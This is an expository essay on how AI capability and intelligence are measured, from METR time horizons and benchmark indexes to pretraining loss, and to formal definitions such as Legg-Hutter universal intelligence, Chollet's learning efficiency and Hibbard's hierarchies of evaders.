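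METR's method is close to item response theory. METR measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, so the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to the ability parameter *θ*. If *θ* rises by a fixed amount every six months, the horizon is multiplied by a fixed factor over the same period. The same successes and failures would then show steady progress on the ability scale and exponential progress in hours.

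Although hours are a ratio scale, a model with a 12-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a six-hour horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

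Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same because all the logarithms shift by the same amount. A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR's human times might have such a bias if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

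The scale also becomes unreliable at the top. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model had solved nearly all the tasks and METR had few very long ones, many with only estimates of how long a person would take. Longer tasks would help, but a task that nobody has completed has no measured human time, so the method can't reliably measure abilities far beyond those of people.

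In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks whose results a computer can check but were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon in hours therefore depends on which tasks are in the set, and a model may be able to handle a five-hour programming task but not a five-hour research decision.

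### Whether progress is speeding up

Claims that AI progress is accelerating make sense only if differences between scores are meaningful, and whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, but faster progress on other measures from around the time reasoning models appeared. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on.

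Even on a single index, the trend depends on which companies' models are included. In a 2026 comment on the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. In separate trends for each company, OpenAI's scores began to rise faster at that time, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. The industry's best score comes from whichever company is ahead, so it can start rising faster when a single company changes its training.

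If a new model does better than its predecessor on every measure, it ranks higher despite these disagreements. But the disagreements affect forecasts, because extending a straight line in *θ*, in hours or in percentage points gives very different predictions.

### Scoring abilities separately

Some researchers score a model's abilities separately before combining the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory behind most IQ tests and gives each a maximum of ten points.

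| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

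GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so no choice of positive weights could reverse their order. The weights do affect the size of the gap. If memory storage counted for half of the total, the two scores would be much closer. OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so GPT-5's score of 57% describes a model from August 2025, not the current state of AI.

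The scale stops at 100% by design. A model that knew far more than any person would still get only ten points for general knowledge, so the score can measure how close a machine is to an educated adult but not how far it exceeds one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models as narrower than an educated adult overall but "far smarter on some specific tasks".

Adding up the points also lets strength in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to this and proposes a family of averages that penalise uneven profiles. If the ten scores are *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the average with exponent *p* is

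((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores count for more. At *p* = 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The proposed measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

A penalty is well justified when a task needs several abilities at once, as in the process overlap theory of human intelligence. But these numbers depend heavily on the value used in place of a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the method replaces it with a very small constant, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% of full marks as the constant would give about 39% for the same model. The paper also argues that 24% is more realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2,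 a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard the designers made the questions.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality, or how widely and reliably a model performs, instead of an underlying intelligence. They point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only the easiest tasks and the other fails only the hardest. To tell such models apart, they plot success against difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by the spread of the successes along the difficulty axis.

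This measure of generality is useful only alongside a measure of ability. If a model completes every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the formula gives it a spread proportional to that difficulty to the power 1.5. A model that stops at difficulty 1 therefore gets about 32 times the generality score of one that stops at difficulty 10, although it is much weaker. The approach also requires tasks to have the same order of difficulty for every model, and Fithian's results show that the time humans take is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI systems.

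### Predicting text as a measure of intelligence

Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from this process. Pachocki proposes using how well models predict text to compare models from different developers and to set shared safety standards.

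Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. The loss for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. For example, if a model gives the two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better.

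This scale has a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. In a text that records fair coin tosses, the best possible prediction gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the average loss on new tosses cannot fall below 0.69. Ordinary text is more predictable in some places and less in others, but the principle is the same:

expected loss = entropy of the text + cost of wrong probabilities

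The entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor, and the second term is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated a floor of about 1.69 per token for the text they used. The floor applies to new text from the same source, since a model that had memorised a particular file could predict it perfectly.

A model whose loss is close to the floor may still have many useful abilities left to gain. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, and a new model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.00046. A large gain in ability may therefore barely lower the average loss, and better guesses about formatting may lower it more.

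OpenAI published losses for 13 models, measured on part of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by 2% a year before then and by 14% a year afterwards.

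Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a change matching the one in the loss trend, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the loss trend changed because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements together. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts this.

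The two kinds of measure also give different results for particular models. GPT-4o and o3 have capability scores of 127 and 149, but Lorica notes that their pretraining loss was roughly the same. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. This is because much of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and actions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on this stage.

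Comparing companies by loss is even harder. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. However, the companies measured loss on different texts, so their figures are not on the same scale. Using the same text would solve only part of the problem, because a model whose training data happened to resemble that text would have an advantage. To compare models trained on different data, Patel and Han therefore averaged ten benchmarks instead of using loss.

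## Can a mathematical definition rank every possible agent?

Benchmark indexes depend on which tests people happened to write and how they weighted them. A definition that covered every possible test and derived the weights from a general principle would avoid this. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They began with the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that idea mathematically.

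### Building the measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

Legg and Hutter's first example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that guess is right in only 18% of rounds, while guessing two heads is right in 81%. So an agent that counts the heads and switches to guessing two will earn much more than one that doesn't.

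The value V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the value lies between 0 and 1. They rejected the usual alternative, discounting later rewards, because someone would have to choose the discount rate. A rate of 5% per step, for example, produces agents that plan only about 20 steps ahead.

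The measure covers all computable environments, and because there are infinitely many, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that because intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, a test of intelligence should on average reward them for doing so.

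An agent's score is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Since no value exceeds 1, the infinite sum is a definite number between 0 and 1. Any two numbers can be compared, so the measure puts all agents in a total order, including agents that nobody could build.

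Some agents are easy to rank under this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. A program that also remembers its own previous action does better, since it can learn, for example, to alternate between two buttons. Legg and Hutter were unsure where to put humans. Much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The measure could therefore rank agents very differently from a test of tasks people want done.

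The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment μ that it might be in and gives each a starting probability of 2^(−K(μ)). It updates these probabilities after each observation and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can do this exactly, because no program can compute K.

### Estimating a score that no program can compute

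No program can compute K for every string, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This second program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program so short can print. Trying more programs and running them for longer can reveal shorter ones that print a given string, but in general there is no way to know when the shortest has been found.

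Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided computing K by randomly generating the programs that define environments. If coin tosses determine a program's bits, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰. Short programs therefore come up more often without any added weighting, and a plain average of the agent's rewards estimates its score. This changes the measure slightly, because every program that defines an environment now adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest.

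Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth for random events. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

With 100,000 turns per environment, six agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, at the top. On shorter runs, MC-AIXI's rank changed while the other five kept their order, apparently because its model of the world learned slowly but eventually became powerful. Even with fixed weights, how agents rank can therefore depend on how long they have to learn.

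### Changing the reference machine

An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which depends on the reference machine. Suppose agents A and B do equally well in every environment except X and Y. On one reference machine, the shortest program for X has 2 bits and the shortest for Y has 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On a second machine, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

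| Agent | Value in X | Value in Y | Score with X at 2 bits, Y at 5 | Score with X at 5 bits, Y at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.206 | 0.075 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.234 |

On the first machine, A's score from these environments is 0.8/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.206, twice B's. On the second machine, with the same two agents, B's score is about three times A's.

Switching from one universal machine to another can change K by up to a fixed number of bits, and so change the weight by up to a fixed factor. A difference of 3 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 8, and a difference of 100 bits by about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine can change agents' relative intelligence.

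Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and the computer scientist Jan Leike worked out how large the effect could be. Their measure uses discounted rewards but is otherwise nearly the same. Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable agent, however foolish, such as an idler that always does nothing. For the idler, they define a trap, an environment that behaves just like the weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, the trap gives no reward from then on.

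On a suitable universal machine, the trap's program is so short that the trap gets a weight of 1/2, while the original mixture gets *ε*/2, where *ε* is a small number such as 0.01. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate reference machine. If AIXI uses this machine and does nothing, its experience is the same whether or not it is in the trap, so the probability it assigns to the trap stays at 1/(1 + *ε*), or about 99%. Any other action therefore has a 99% chance of ending all reward, and its expected value is below 0.01 even if the remaining 1% would bring the maximum reward. If AIXI can expect more than 0.01 by doing nothing, it does nothing.

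The same method can bring the score of any computable agent, not just the idler, as close to the maximum as one likes, given a suitable reference machine for the measure. AIXI can also score near the bottom. Leike and Hutter define an environment that never gives any reward if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and always gives full reward if it starts with any other. On a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while other agents score close to 1. This is consistent with AIXI's optimality, which holds only when AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

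The gaps between agents' scores also depend on the machine. If an environment decided by the first action has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999. For agents with a limited lifetime, Leike and Hutter even construct a machine on which all agents tie.

Dominance doesn't depend on weights, so it might seem to offer a ranking without a reference machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, no agent dominates another. Take two agents that would act differently in some situation. One environment leads up to that situation, then pays the full reward forever if the agent does what the first would do, and nothing if it does anything else. The first agent does better there, and a mirror-image environment favours the second. Even the idler is therefore undominated. The first section's point about longer lists of tasks here reaches its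 limit, since a list of every computable task leaves no dominance at all. (The no-free-lunch theorems are a separate result, about averages over all problems.)

Restricting the list to simple environments doesn't help much, because the environments in this proof need only a finite number of internal states. Restoring dominance would require excluding environments in which a single arbitrary action decides everything. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about which environments matter.

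### Whether some reference machines are more natural

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines used in their dogmatic and indifferent cases unnatural. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple machines, with few internal states and symbols. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

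Legg and Veness have some evidence for this. They varied the number of values that BF's memory cells could hold and changed the order in which programs wrote the observation and the reward, and the results stayed much the same. But these are all variants of one language, and Legg and Veness describe their support for the claim as a single data point. A language built around lists and one built around logical rules could both be called natural, but Legg and Veness point out that the first would favour agents good at handling lists and the second would favour agents good at logic.

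The defence also needs a definition of "natural". In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to supply one by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with easily simulated machines coming up more often. A machine's long-run share of the simulations could have measured how natural it was, but Müller found that no stable distribution of shares exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but the result then depends on which standard is chosen. Some bad machines would also pass this test. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine with *ε* = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs written for the original one.

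So the formula ranks every agent, but only after someone has chosen a reference machine, and there is no agreed reason to prefer one machine over another. This is the problem of weights from the first section in another form. A more cautious rule would rank one agent above another only if the first scored higher on every machine in some agreed set. That rule would probably still put MC-AIXI above the random agent, but it would give only a partial order, with many pairs left unranked.

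### Environments as voters

Instead of adding up rewards, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) has each environment vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. The size of the lead doesn't count, because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives essentially the same environment.

Simple majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general result about rules that combine the rankings of finitely many voters over three or more options into one ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, then one voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

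If environments are the voters, a dictator is a single environment that decides every comparison between agents. Alexander shows that this would be a bad test of intelligence, because for any agent in a given environment, there is another that earns the same reward by repeating the same actions in the same order from memory, ignoring everything it observes.

The Legg-Hutter measure avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of rewards as well as their order. This requires assuming that rewards in different environments are on a common scale, so that a reward of 0.5 in a coin game counts as much as one of 0.5 in chess before the weights are applied.

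Alexander avoids a dictator in another way, by using infinitely many environments. In 1972 Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that Arrow's conditions allow rules without a dictator in the infinite case. Such a rule uses an ultrafilter, which determines which sets of environments are winning blocs. For any set of environments, either the set or its complement is a winning bloc, but not both. A winning bloc remains one when environments are added, and the overlap of two winning blocs is also a winning bloc. One agent ranks above another if it earns more in every environment of some winning bloc.

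The result is a total order, so the ranking never goes in a circle. If A beats B on one winning bloc and B beats C on another, then A beats C on their overlap, which is also a winning bloc. The definition therefore ranks every agent in Alexander's framework, which covers agents and environments without randomness.

Nobody can use this order. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but they cannot write one down. In such an ultrafilter, no finite set of environments is a winning bloc, so no finite number of test results can affect which agent ranks higher. If A does better in infinitely many environments and B does better in infinitely many others, which one ranks higher depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter.

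An agent can also be a real improvement on another without ranking higher. Suppose that, on the chosen list of environments, A does better than B whenever the first observation is an even number, and B does better whenever it is odd. A third agent that copies A in the even cases and B in the odd ones dominates both. But either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning bloc, so the third agent only ties with whichever agent is better there.

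### Learning efficiency

The Legg-Hutter measure counts only reward. An agent that looked up every action in a gigantic table of prepared answers would score as highly as one that worked out the same actions. Legg and Hutter accept this because they judge an agent by how well it performs.

The AI researcher François Chollet took a different view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For Chollet, skill at a task is not intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over a stated scope of tasks. In simplified form, the contribution of each task is

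generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution goes beyond what the training examples supply. The formula then averages over the tasks in the scope, giving more weight to those judged more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems reach the required skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, both starting with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 1.1. Their scores are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so the first is four times as efficient, although they now perform equally well. The table of prepared answers would score very low because nearly all of its solution is prior knowledge.

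Chollet does not try to cover all possible tasks. The accompanying benchmark, ARC, consists of coloured-grid puzzles that each give a few examples of a hidden rule. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as counting and recognising objects. This makes the comparison with humans fairer, but it also ties the scope to human abilities.

Someone still has to choose the scope, the value of each task and the level of skill required. If one system learns languages quickly and another learns spatial puzzles quickly, changing the scope can reverse their ranking. The full definition also measures knowledge and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so it cannot be computed exactly, and it too depends on a reference machine.

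Efficiency is also different from capability. A machine trained on far more text than anyone could read might outperform people at every task in the scope and still score below them on Chollet's measure, because it needed so much more experience. That measure may be the better guide to how quickly a machine will master something new, but whether a machine is ultraintelligent in Good's sense depends on its performance.

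### Definitions proposed in 2026

Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. The definition has three parts: deliberate prediction, fast reactive prediction and "gainability", the capacity to turn predictions into benefits. Chen would test deliberate prediction with plenty of time and reactive prediction with a single quick attempt. Two agents with different strengths can be ranked only if the parts have weights. Gainability also depends partly on what an agent wants. Chen raises a related problem for definitions based on reward. A person may give up points in a puzzle game to enjoy it more, while a program pursues only the score, so the person's lower score partly reflects a different goal.

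*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of its full description in bits. This measure separates memorising from general rules. A multiplication table needs more entries for every new problem, so its density falls as it grows. The multiplication method taught in school takes about 800 bits to describe and works for numbers of any length. For two 100-digit numbers there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible problems, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 664, so the method's density is 664/800, or 0.83. For two 1,000-digit numbers it is 8.3.

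In Choi's terms, a system "knows" a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain gets larger. The same 800-bit method therefore scores higher on longer problems, even though its ability has not changed. The criterion also puts the school method, a chess engine and the human brain in one class without ranking them. Ranking them by density at a fixed size gives odd results. With Choi's figure of about 10¹⁴ bits for the brain, a person multiplying 100-digit numbers has a density of about 7 × 10⁻¹², while a single logic gate has 0.25. Choi attributes the low figure to the breadth of what the brain can do and says that density depends on the chosen domain and level of description. Density is a reasonable measure of how compactly a system stores an ability, but a poor one for comparing minds that can do many things.

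Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every definition of general intelligence depends on such choices. An agent counts as general only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget. To prove that the distribution matters, Majumdar puts all the weight on a task the agent does well, so that it qualifies as general, and then on a task it does badly, so that it fails.

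This is correct, but nobody would call an agent general for succeeding at one task, so we can conclude little from the proof about realistic distributions. Majumdar also writes that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make an agent fail. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it uses a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. For example, if an agent must succeed on 95% of tasks and currently succeeds on all of them, more than 5% of the weight has to move to tasks it fails before it falls below that threshold.

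These theorems are about whether one agent passes a threshold, not whether the ranking of two agents can reverse. An agent that does at least as well as another on every task in the set never ranks below it, even under a distribution where neither counts as general.

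## Is there a highest possible intelligence?

A measure that ranks every agent can still have a best possible agent. Hutter imagines a tic-tac-toe world, where the limit is perfect play and people reach it easily. He contrasts this with chess, where perfect play is also the limit but nobody has reached it.

Tic-tac-toe and chess both have best strategies because they are finite. An analyst can label every final position as a win, a draw or a loss, and then work backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to one that the opponent wins. The remaining positions are draws. This method, called minimax search, eventually labels the starting position, and a player who follows the labels gets the best result possible against a perfect opponent. A computer can quickly label all 5,478 positions in tic-tac-toe,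 but chess has more than 10⁴⁴. Hutter thinks the universe may hold enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect player of Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions on a full-sized board. If chess were the only task, then, intelligence would have an upper limit in theory, but players could keep improving without ever reaching it.

Even in tic-tac-toe, the best play depends on the opponent, although Hutter considers the meaning of intelligence in the tic-tac-toe world "beyond dispute". Two players who never lose can differ in how often they beat beginners. If the first player opens in a corner, seven of the eight possible replies lose against best play, compared with four after an opening in the centre. Because the game has finitely many strategies, there is still a best possible result against any fixed group of fallible opponents, but not every player who never loses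 will achieve it.

The Legg-Hutter measure is more like chess. Since AIXI is uncomputable, Hutter concludes that machines can get ever closer to its maximum score without reaching it. They can come as close as one likes, because a finite number of simple environments carry nearly all the weight, and since the total reward in each is at most 1, almost all of it comes within some finite number of turns. A program with a table of AIXI's choices for those turns would therefore score almost as well as AIXI. Nobody could compute the table, but it is finite, so such a program exists. If no program matches AIXI's score, then for every program there is a better one, so there is no most intelligent machine even though the scale has a maximum.

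Defining intelligence as learning efficiency also sets an upper limit, at least on a fixed task. Suppose a hidden rule is equally likely to be any of 1,024 possibilities, and each example rules out half of those that remain. No learner can be sure of the rule before the tenth example. A learner that starts with a correct hunch may need fewer examples, but the hunch counts as prior knowledge in an efficiency measure. A machine at this limit could still think faster or take on harder tasks.

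### Turning a bounded scale into an unbounded one

Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily from 0 to 1, the score for perfect play, over one unit of time. The first section's rescaling, 1/(1 − *I*), gives the same program a different set of scores:

| Time | *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

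Both columns rank the versions of the program in the same order. The score rises steadily to 1 in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it passes every finite number before the period ends. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany it. He finds the original scale more plausible, because an extra 0.001 on it makes a program only a tiny bit more intelligent, and a program that plays perfectly is only 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001. But this reasoning already assumes that differences and ratios on the original scale are meaningful.

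The choice between the two scales must depend on what the numbers represent. Suppose *I* is the share of games that a player does not lose. Then 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of games up to and including the first loss. Improving from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the expected losses in 1,000 games from ten to one. If each loss costs a dollar, the improvement saves nine dollars. If the first loss ends the player's career, the improvement makes the career ten times as long on average. Both units are reasonable, and they suit different purposes. The claim that intelligence can grow without bound has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit and explains what it stands for.

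Hutter also has doubts about the bounded scale. In a society of machines that all score close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as split seconds decide races. Hutter calls this analogy weak, but small advantages add up in long contests. A machine that wins 50.1% of independent rounds against a rival would win a contest of a million rounds about 98% of the time.

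It is also unclear where humans are on the scale. If they are far below the maximum, machines could improve so much that people would experience the change as an explosion, even though the scale is bounded. If humans are close to the maximum, a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but they could still understand it. Hutter doubts that humans are near-optimal but cannot rule it out, since behaviour that once seemed irrational has often turned out to be rational given the right goal. Minds at the maximum could differ only in their speed and the information they had. People not far below it could then record what the machines did and follow it in slow motion.

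These doubts all concern a measure with a maximum. Hutter also allows that the real world may be so much richer than chess that the right scale for it has no maximum.

### Tests that keep getting harder

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard proposed a measure of intelligence without a maximum. Hibbard objected that the Legg-Hutter measure gives difficult environments so little weight that success in them adds almost nothing to an agent's score. Hibbard also objected that it counts rewards from the first step, whereas people usually get time to learn before anyone judges them.

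Hibbard's test is a guessing game between two programs, a predictor (the agent being tested) and an evader. In each round, each program chooses 0 or 1. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor passes against an evader if it wins every round from some point on.

The difficulty of the test depends on the computing resources of the evaders. In one version, each evader is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Its next state and next choice depend only on its current state and the predictor's last choice. An agent's level is the largest *m* for which it passes against every evader with *m* states or fewer. There are four one-state evaders: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one repeats the predictor's last choice and one plays the opposite.

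An agent can beat all four by elimination. It lists them, predicts whatever the first on the list would do, and crosses off every evader whose behaviour doesn't fit what has happened. Each wrong prediction removes at least one evader, so the agent makes at most three mistakes. The same method works for any *m*, but the list grows quickly, and with ten states it already contains more than 10²⁶ evaders.

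No agent passes at every level, because an evader can simulate the agent and play the opposite of what the agent is about to predict. The evader has to track the agent's state and its own last choice, so it needs no more than twice as many states as the agent. An agent with *k* states therefore has a level below 2*k*. Every agent has a finite level, and for every level there is an agent that reaches it, so the scale has no top.

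Hibbard's other version limits the evaders' computing time instead of their states. At level 50, an evader may use fewer than 50 steps per round. At level 150, the limit grows with the length of the game and is 500 steps in the tenth round. In this version, the proof that each agent has a finite level covers only agents whose own computing time does not grow too fast. This restriction is very loose and allows any program built from ordinary arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

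This shows that a measure of prediction can have no upper limit, but the levels are a crude guide to intelligence. An agent's level depends on its worst failure. A predictor that could predict every evader with up to a million states, except those that play 1 every time, would be at level 0. The levels also have no top because there are always more powerful opponents. Hibbard accepts that computing resources are an important part of what the levels measure, and sees value in knowing whether an agent can succeed regardless of the resources it uses.

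The numbering raises a further problem. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates Hibbard's basic idea, judging agents by how fast the running times of the opponents they defeat can grow, from a "somewhat arbitrary" way of numbering those growth rates. Suppose one agent beats all opponents whose running time in round *n* grows like *n*, a second beats those up to *n*², a third those up to *n*³, and so on. Another agent beats all those up to 2ⁿ, which eventually overtakes every power of *n*. This agent belongs above the whole infinite series, but if the series uses up levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, no whole number is left for it.

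### Counting beyond the whole numbers

Mathematicians have numbers for this purpose, called ordinals, which are different from ordinal scales. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow it, and ω·2 comes after all of those. The sequence continues through ω·3, ω² and far larger ordinals, and there is always a next one.

Although one can count up through the ordinals forever, any decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. A step down from ω must land on a whole number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps. From ω·2, one might step down to ω + 5, take five steps to reach ω, and then drop to a whole number.

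*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses ordinals as levels of intelligence. Programs can represent some of these ordinals. A program that stops at once without printing anything represents 0. A program that prints that program represents 1, and one that prints the program for 1 represents 2. In general, if everything a program prints represents an ordinal, the program represents the smallest ordinal above all of those. A short loop that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore represents ω. Ordinals that programs can represent in this way are called computable.

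Alexander's agents only state facts, and for each agent, some Turing machine could list everything it knows. An agent recognises a program if it knows that the program stands for an ordinal. The agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which it recognises a program. An agent that recognises only the programs for whole numbers has level ω. If it also recognises the loop for ω, it has level ω + 1.

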